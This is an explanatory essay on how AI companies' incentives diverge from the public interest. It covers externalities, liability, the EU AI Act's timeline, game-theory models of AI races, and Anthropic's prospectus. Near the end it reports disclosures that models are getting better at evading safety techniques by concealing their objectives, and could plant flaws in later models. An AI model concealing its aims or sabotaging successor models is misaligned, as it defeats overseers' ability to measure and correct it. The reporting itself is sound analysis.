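# How AI companies' incentives differ from the public interest, and what public pressure changes

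## Why companies and governments respond differently to AI risk

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software and carry out long tasks. These companies earn more when they release a better model sooner, and much of that gain goes to their owners and staff. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, most of the loss falls on patients who had no say in the release. Democratic governments answer to those patients but usually act late, often after the companies have released newer models. Public opinion and visible accidents sometimes push companies or governments to act sooner.

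### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Factory smoke is the textbook case, and the same problem arises in AI safety.

A company is about to release a model. Extra testing and repair would cost $20 million and remove a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected harm from skipping that work (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is $100 million. The company would bear only $15 million of this, through lost business and cleanup costs, and outsiders would bear the other $85 million.

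The precaution costs the company $20 million and saves it $15 million, so the company is $5 million better off without it. Counting everyone, including the company, the precaution saves $100 million, for a net gain of $80 million. Even careful managers who accept all these figures can decline it, because the company pays the whole cost and outsiders get most of the benefit.

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents expected harm H, and the company bears a fraction s of that harm. The company takes the precaution if C is less than sH, but the public would want it to do so if C is less than H. If H is $100 million and s is 15%, the two disagree about every precaution that costs between $15 million and $100 million.

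### How liability, customers and reputation change the sum

Suppose courts would make the company compensate victims for a tenth of the outside harm. Its expected loss would rise by $8.5 million to $23.5 million, which is more than the $20 million precaution costs. So even partial liability can be enough to make the company take a cheap precaution. If the same protection cost $60 million, the company would still decline it, even though the public would want it.

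Customers can also change a company's decision. If business buyers would pay an extra $6 million for a better-tested model, the precaution is worth $21 million to the company. Competition can discourage the precaution. If the testing delays the release and a rival earns $30 million that the company would otherwise have made, the precaution costs the company $50 million in total. The public loses much less from the delay because the rival's customers still get a product. A rule that binds all competing companies removes much of this competitive loss because the rival has to wait too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

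Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. The same $100 million of expected harm could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. A company with $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million, and it would decline the $20 million precaution no matter how severe the courts were.

The courts' position is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues explain that victims can already sue under ordinary law, but they may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. The EU has tried to make such claims easier with its new Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and, according to a European Parliament summary, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers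 at Covington write on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that claimants will not have to prove fault, and that courts may presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They add that countries may still excuse a producer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time, and that nine had opted to keep this defence by August 2026. The defence could help AI developers, who often cannot explain why their models produce a given output.

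The EU had planned a second law, specifically on AI liability. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* reports that ITI, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, urged the EU to consider withdrawing it, arguing that more liability would make investment costlier. The EU later withdrew it. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *New product liability risks for AI products*, treats the withdrawal as making the product directive more important.

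Reputation is a weaker force than it looks, at least when companies harm outsiders. The best evidence comes from other industries. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied how British financial firms' share prices changed when regulators announced penalties. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines, but they were associated only with misconduct that hurt customers or investors, not third parties. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that polluting companies lost roughly as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little of the loss to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the work with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

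These studies cover banks and polluters, and a large AI accident might frighten investors in ways that an oil leak does not. Still, the pattern fits companies' financial incentives. A company can lose a paying client if its model gives bad answers, but if hackers use the model to attack a hospital, the patients can't take their business elsewhere because they were never the company's customers. In a VoxEU column, Armour and his co-authors concluded that penalties should be much larger for wrongs against third parties, since the market punishes those wrongs so little.

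### Why governments act later

A government could close the gap by requiring the precaution, but it usually knows less than the company does. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how a model did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Officials may therefore learn of a danger from the company responsible for it, or from the news.

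Governments also need legal authority, because a regulator can investigate or fine a company only where a law allows it. Regulators can act quickly when the law already exists. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X under its law on online platforms, after sexualised images linked to X's Grok tool appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If no law exists, a legislature has to write one. Major legislation typically takes years and the best AI systems improve from month to month, so a rule can be out of date before it takes effect. For instance, some rules identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can improve results by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which such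 a threshold does not count.

Some of the delay is defensible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. Dario Amodei, who as Anthropic's chief executive has a stake in how governments regulate his company, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that detailed safety rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers, and that it was right to ask companies only for transparency at first. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block a release, and he worries that policy is at least a year behind the technology. Early caution about regulation is consistent with later alarm only if the political system can act faster once the evidence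 arrives.

Governments also compete with each other. If officials believe that other countries will not adopt similar safety rules, they may see a domestic rule as an advantage for foreign industry. Companies face the same problem with their rivals, but countries have no world legislature to impose a common rule on them.

Officials also have to consider blame. They can be blamed for permitting a product that goes on to hurt people, because the victims are visible, or for blocking one, because its maker and investors can point to lost jobs and growth. Preventing an accident doesn't make headlines or win votes, so officials gain little by acting early. After a disaster, they can defend restrictions much more easily.

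### The EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement

The EU AI Act is an example of these delays. It sorts uses of AI by risk, bans a few, and sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. A separate part covers general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must then agree on a text. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

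| Date | Step | Time since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| 9 December 2023 | Council and Parliament reach a deal | 2 years 7 months |
| 21 May 2024 | Council gives final approval | 3 years 1 month |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| February 2025 | First eight bans take effect | 3 years 9 months |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
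| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems | 6 years 7 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside other products | 7 years 3 months |

The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act regulated AI by its intended use and had no separate rules for models with many possible uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and negotiators spent much of 2023 arguing over how the law should cover such models. The Commission could not fine their makers until more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

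In the year before August 2026, the EU AI Act required companies to tell the European Commission when they were developing one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the large-scale risks, but the Commission could not yet enforce these duties. Its AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies and still prefers to try dialogue first, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If dialogue fails, the office can now demand information, test a model, order changes or have the model withdrawn. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

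Staffing limits what the office can do with those powers. The office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. A first serious use of the powers may be close, as formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

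The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 but have been delayed. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the deadline. The change took about seven months, compared with 37 for the original Act. An amendment that mostly moves dates is far easier to write than a new law, and the approaching deadline added pressure, but the comparison does suggest that the EU's procedures can go faster when governments want them to. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, called the change "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", in a press release republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

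An official deciding whether to open the first AI case could expect anger either way. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the amendment was mostly cosmetic and gave Brussels more time without fixing the law. Civil-society groups, as Soares reports, wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use their new powers "with confidence and resolve". Around the same time, after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

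### Where governments' interests differ from the public's

Governments have aims of their own besides serving the public. In November 2023, late in the AI Act negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of the most powerful models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first with no penalties for breaking them. TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that the AI companies Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, both opposed rules on such models. Both governments were also putting public money into AI. Cédric O, who had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs, was a part-owner of Mistral and advised it, and he warned that the Act could "kill" the company. The German state of Baden-Württemberg was already using Aleph Alpha's technology in its administration.

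The German economy minister, Robert Habeck, answered critics, "If Europe has the best regulation but no European companies, we haven't won much." This is a fair point, because citizens have an interest in jobs and in not depending on foreign suppliers. But a minister who champions a company, or buys from it, has reasons to go easy on it that are unrelated to how risky its models are. The three governments did not get all they wanted here, since the final Act put binding duties on the most advanced models.

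Even when a government is strict with companies about accidents, its security services and armed forces may want AI for surveillance or weapons that many citizens would fear. Amodei warns that automated forces could carry out unlawful orders that trained human soldiers might refuse.

### How public sentiment reaches decision-makers

Public anger affects a company or a government only when somebody acts on it. Customers can act fastest, by cancelling a subscription the day they read a news story, which makes the company bear more of the harm itself. A large business or a government department has far more influence as a customer than a single user does. But customers mostly respond to what happens to them or offends them, so they put little pressure on companies over risks to people who aren't customers.

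Employees and investors put pressure on AI companies from inside. Skilled researchers are hard to replace and know things that regulators do not, so a resignation or a leak can hurt the company. Investors can demand better risk controls, but they also profit from speed, so they may well push for faster development instead. Companies under pressure from customers or staff often offer voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to keep.

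Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes to others, and a lawsuit can force it to make internal documents public. But a claimant must prove an injury, so lawsuits work better for a harmed individual than for a risk spread thinly over millions of people. Regulators respond to complaints and press coverage as well as to their own evidence, and they can act quickly if they already have the necessary powers.

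Elections are slow, but they can produce a rule that applies to every company. Much depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, buy or protest, as distinct from their opinion about it. Large majorities may tell pollsters they want AI regulated and then vote on food prices. A sudden, visible harm, which political scientists call a focusing event, can raise salience for a while and prompt several kinds of public pressure at once. Industry uses the same methods. In June 2023, more than 150 executives signed an open letter against the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. A few months earlier, more than 50 experts and institutions had signed a report asking for tougher treatment of general-purpose models.

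### Four tests of a response

Companies and governments often announce something after a public outcry. Four tests help to judge the announcement's value: speed, substance, persistence, and what would probably have happened without the pressure.

Comparing how quickly companies and governments respond to AI risk requires measuring both how long they take to announce a response and how long it takes for behaviour to change. For example, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began a year before anyone could enforce them.

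A response has substance if it changes what a company builds, releases or pays for, and if someone outside the company can check the change. A new committee or a statement of principles may lead to such a change, but is not one yet. A response persists if the change lasts after attention moves elsewhere. Voluntary commitments are the clearest concern because the company that made them can drop them. Laws can weaken too, as happened with the high-risk duties.

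The last test is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure. It helps to check whether the plans predate the outcry, whether companies or countries that faced no pressure made similar moves, and whether there was a commercial reason to do the same thing anyway. For example, public alarm about ChatGPT cannot explain why the EU decided to regulate AI, because the AI Act had already been proposed. France, which then chaired the Council, had also proposed regulating general-purpose models in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The alarm may have made the rules on those models stricter, or helped them survive the resistance of late 2023. The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent is more likely to be a result of pressure. Negotiators added it to the 2026 amendment, a package meant to lighten the rules, in the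 months after the Grok images appeared, and it took effect on 2 December 2026.

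## Competition between AI companies and spending on safety

Companies choose how careful to be while guessing what their rivals will do, and one company's shortcut can give another a reason to take one too. The example of the $20 million precaution, in which extra testing could also cost a company $30 million in business lost to a rival, treated the rival's behaviour as fixed.

Game theory, the branch of mathematics that covers such choices, calls the point where they settle a Nash equilibrium. No player could then do better by changing its own choice alone, but all the players may still be worse off than if they had changed together. Companies keep much of the evidence about their safety work private, so researchers have relied mainly on game-theory models. These models help explain what would make a race dangerous, but most of their probabilities are assumptions.

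### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of success, and the alternative is disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

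A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Skill varies at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with lowering safety. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1.

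When µ is 1 and enmity is full, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2 and face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

Surprisingly, this race is more dangerous when the teams know how skilled they are. If the two hostile teams each learn their own skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. The chance is also 67% if both teams know each other's skill, because a leader with a close rival could lose its lead by being too cautious.

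Adding teams to an AI race can lower the risk of disaster. This happens when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the weak teams take the risks but rarely win. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 6, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

### Why companies may race at a loss

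*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies and their resources affect a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed, which helps it finish first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows it down. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

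Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they still race to reach it. Dziuda, who teaches at the Harris School of Public Policy, explained in an article from the school (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

Suppose two firms are racing, and there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that costs each of them $100 billion, whichever firm causes it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns $10 billion. A firm with an even chance of winning expects to earn $4.25 billion and lose $15 billion, for a net loss of $10.75 billion. If it drops out and its rival continues with the same risk, it expects to lose $15 billion. Each firm therefore loses less by racing if the other races, although both would avoid any loss by stopping together.

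Tan reaches a similar conclusion in *The Suicide Region* about a race to deploy AGI first. If a catastrophe would harm both sides equally no matter who caused it, a player would suffer the same harm whether it went first or let its rival go first, so that harm doesn't affect its choice. A larger possible catastrophe therefore deters racing only if the player that causes it would bear enough of the harm itself.

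Many proposals for slowing AI would limit companies' computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, more resources let each firm do more safety work while also developing faster, so a limit on computing power could raise the chance of catastrophe, whereas the same limit would lower that chance if there were more firms than the critical number. A regulator would have to know which case applied, and the critical number depends on quantities that nobody can measure well. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each, though she notes that competition often benefits consumers.

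Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support a common rule because it reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety. A chief executive who calls for regulation may therefore be protecting the company's interests, but that does not make the regulation a bad idea.

Even firms that would all prefer to stop development need a way to know whether their rivals have stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to end development permanently, with the danger ending only when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, competition advances the technology only to a limited extent, because a firm that stops can count on its rival to follow. If detection is slow, the first firm to stop falls behind for a long time, and both may race until disaster strikes. Distrust can have the same effect, since a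 firm gains little by stopping if it thinks its rival never will. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

Armstrong and colleagues found that it was safer for teams not to know their rivals' skill, because a team that knows this can work out how much safety to give up in order to win. But a firm that knows its rival has stopped has less reason to continue. Inspectors might therefore do better to report whether companies are obeying a limit than to publish how advanced their unreleased models are.

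### Three companies and a shared risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three frontier AI companies would develop AI in a race than under a common rule. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Each company chooses a fixed share for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%.

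Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what companies decide. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research only doubles the pace of progress, but better models also speed up the research, making it ten times as fast by the end for the same computing power. At full speed, the whole period takes 18 months, and the second half of the capability gain takes only about three months. A company that halves the share of its computing power it devotes to capability research reaches the same capability only four months later, because its stock of computers keeps growing.

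The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, if none has happened yet. Gan has in mind a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, and calculates the hazard as:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of using a model with capability F, and k(F) is the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

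A company that slows down knows more about safety by the time it reaches each capability level, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks at that level. With Gan's main figures, the extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the extra exposure increases it. If companies learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add danger.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys all three businesses. A company that speeds up therefore puts all three at risk, but it considers only the damage to its own business, which is a third of the total. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

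Speed also improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, which is worth three times as much as the business each company keeps if it survives. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. A company one year ahead of two rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

These incentives determine how much another month must improve safety before a company will accept the delay. Gan assumes that money loses 0.25% of its value for each month a company waits. A common rule delays every company equally and leaves the odds of winning the prize unchanged, so the companies as a group accept another month if it lowers H by at least 0.0025. A company acting alone counts a third of the damage, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.0075. Waiting alone also makes it fall behind and lowers its odds of winning the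 prize, which adds another 0.075. A racing company therefore waits only if the month lowers H by about 0.083, 33 times what the group would require.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
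| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule that Gan considers would allow almost no computing power for capability research for nearly six years. The chance of catastrophe would be 5.8% under this rule, and 4.1% if the rule also raised safety research to 25% of computing power. If the rule raised safety research to 25% without limiting speed, the racing companies would put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%.

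One careful company cannot achieve much on its own either. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Gan therefore expects that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the companies as much as the common rule would, because none of them could get ahead. But in practice companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals. The calculation covers AI that escapes its developers' control but leaves out criminals' misuse of published research, which is one of the main objections to openness.

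### How much depends on the assumptions

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets how quickly safety research reduces risk using the same example's estimate that strict regulation could cut the risk to 40%. Gan also assumes the size of the prize, how much is lost by waiting and how computing power turns into progress.

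Gan also set the speed of the race by assuming that racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and then calculated how much a head start must be worth to make them do so. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies behave this way. But it shows that if the dangers are as large as assumed, impatience and the hazard externality are too weak to explain such a fast race, and something like the prize of a head start must be driving it.

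There is no single correct measure of how much of the danger comes from the prize, because the prize and the incentive to ignore part of the damage make each other worse. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If companies already count all the damage that their research threatens to do to the three businesses, removing the prize closes only 39% of the original gap.

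If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. This is a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, but racing is still several times as dangerous as following the rule. The prize's contribution, averaged across the two ways of measuring it, also falls, from 65% to 44%.

Below about 11.8%, the calculation no longer works, because the companies would want to go faster than the assumed speed even with no prize for arriving first. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those surveys are not specifically about companies racing at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but they are a reason to treat the 75% case as pessimistic.

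The common rule is also not the best rule for the public, because it maximises the companies' combined value and leaves out both the harm to everybody else and the benefits customers would get from better AI. Counting deaths and losses outside the industry would favour going slower, while counting the medicines or cheaper services people would get later would favour going faster. An agreement that stops companies endangering one another's businesses can still leave patients in the hospital example unprotected.

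### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The study recruited participants online and analysed 338 people across 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and, in every round, chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time as their rival.

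A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Against a safe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2.4 units and a safe one earned 1. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe choice earned 2 units and a safe one earned 0.6. The race lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know exactly when it would end. The player in front at the end won 100 units, which were shared if players tied.

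A player who won or tied could lose everything they had earned. The chance of losing it rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance, failed. People in the 90% group did not behave more safely than those in the 60% group, and a separate test of willingness to take risks did not predict people's choices in the race.

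The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The strongest predictor was the rival's previous choice. When a player was level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The odds are the chance of an unsafe choice divided by the chance of a safe one.

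The effect of falling behind was less certain. After both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (coefficient for being ahead −0.296, p = 0.048). This result was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move; otherwise, the coefficient was −0.238 (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead slightly more likely to stay unsafe.

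The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them take risks. Even the copying is only an association, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far, not only on the rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for copying only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs testing in a new experiment. Every participant was in a race, so the results can't show how the same people would have behaved without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas real AI companies can pass much of the damage on to outsiders. But companies also have boards, lawyers and customers that might restrain them.

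*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that the game grew out of, and found that regulation can do harm as well as good. When the prize is close and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, developers choose safety without regulation if the chance of a setback is above about 78%. Below about 33%, they do better as a group by taking the risk, so a rule against it makes them worse off. Regulation helps between these thresholds, where developers would be better off if all of them were safe but each has a reason not to be. Counting harm to the wider public, which the thresholds leave out, would justify regulation at lower risks.

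### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies an AI model to several firms, which build competing products on it. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency is fined for these mistakes or its reputation suffers, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it win customers from the others.

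If the agencies chose their safety spending together to maximise their combined profit, they would ignore the business they take from one another. Suppose four agencies offer services that are moderate substitutes, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under Tsoy's formulas, a cost saving is then worth twice as much to the agency that makes it as to the four agencies together. If doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, competition leads each agency to use about 40% more safety data than the group would choose.

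The agencies gain by taking business from their rivals, like the companies in Gan's race. But the firms Tsoy describes pay for their own accidents and get no prize for finishing first, so they compete on safety instead of speed. Adding more firms can still reduce safety spending, because it shrinks each firm's sales and profits.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it recovers only part of the benefit of its safety work, which improves every agency's chatbot. It has to bargain with each agency over the fee, so it may spend too little even when the agencies would together be willing to pay more. Minimum safety standards, larger fines and subsidies can all raise spending in Tsoy's model, but an overly strict standard could lead the agencies to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market.

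Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers a single provider, so the model doesn't include a race between frontier AI companies. It applies to ordinary failures that customers notice, such as bad advice or offensive replies. The studies of banks and polluters also found little market penalty for harming outsiders.

### How far liability and insurance help

Making a company pay for all the harm it causes is not always best, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a company with no rivals will release a model when the public would want it to if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to the company's profit.

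Suppose a safe model would earn its maker $1 billion and give customers another $3 billion of benefits, while an unsafe one would do $8 billion of harm. Liability of $2 billion gives the company the right incentive, because its possible loss is then twice its possible gain, as it is for the public ($8 billion against $4 billion). Both would want to release the model only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be safe. A company liable for the full $8 billion would hold back until the model was almost 90% likely to be safe.

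Competition can upset this balance. If the model is 60% likely to be safe, the company expects to lose $0.2 billion by releasing it now, so it prefers to wait for more tests. But if releasing a safe model first would also win it $0.5 billion of later profit from a rival, that chance adds $0.3 billion to the expected value of releasing now, and the company goes ahead. The public still expects to lose $0.8 billion, because the profit taken from the rival is not a gain to society.

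In this example, raising the liability to $3 billion would correct the company's incentive again. But a court would have to know how much being first was worth, and it would usually decide after the harm had happened. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing the advantage of going first or, if that is not possible, regulating releases directly.

They also find that competition can make companies release models too late. If tests reveal little and the companies' models are similar, each may wait for the other to release first so it can learn from the outcome. More liability would make that delay worse.

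Gan's figures suggest how much liability could reduce the risk in a race. If each company had to count all the damage its research threatens to do to the three businesses, but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, still far above the 5.8% under a common rule. A charge that also covered harm to the public would reduce the chance further. But nobody could collect damages from the companies after a catastrophe that destroyed all three, so they would have to pay for the risk in advance.

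Insurance is one way to do this. The earlier company with $10 billion refused a $20 million precaution against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. If the law made it buy $50 billion of cover, a fair premium for that risk would be $50 million. If the precaution removed the risk and the insurer could verify this, the company would save the whole premium, so it would spend the $20 million.

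If the insurer could not tell whether the company had taken the precaution, it would charge the same premium either way, and the company would still refuse. Cover for the full $100 billion would then weaken the company's reason to take care, because it would no longer lose its own $10 billion in an accident. Economists call this moral hazard.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to outweigh moral hazard. The insurer can inspect companies, charge riskier ones more, require companies to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover them. Trout expects this to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because ordinary market pressure is weakest there.

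Insurers do not always do this work well. Critics of the idea have found that some insurers underpriced risks to win market share, encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide information. Competition between insurers can therefore weaken safety checks, much as competition between AI companies can.

Trout favours a law requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own jointly. A company could not use an insurer that it alone owned, since the risk would stay with the company. A single insurer for the industry would have no rival to undercut and could compare safety practices across companies. It would still have to price accidents that have never happened, and its funds would limit how much it could pay. Trout works for an AI insurance company that could benefit from such a law, although that company did not fund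 the research.

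## What Anthropic told investors about safety and profit

Game-theory models rest on assumptions about how much AI companies care about safety, profit and staying ahead. A prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, gives some direct evidence, because investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and describes its mission as developing AI responsibly, published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion the following month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has postponed its own listing.

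### The risks Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic tells investors that people inside and outside the company worry that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes more specific warnings. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research, so a model with aims its developers did not intend could plant flaws in later models. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

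The company also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. This is a problem for proposals such as Trout's, which would make AI developers insure against catastrophes.

Lawyers list every danger they can think of in risk disclosures, because a company that leaves one out may be sued if it happens, and a sentence about what "could" go wrong is easy to add. Anthropic's statements about what it already does, such as letting Claude carry out safety research, are therefore better evidence than its warnings about what might happen.

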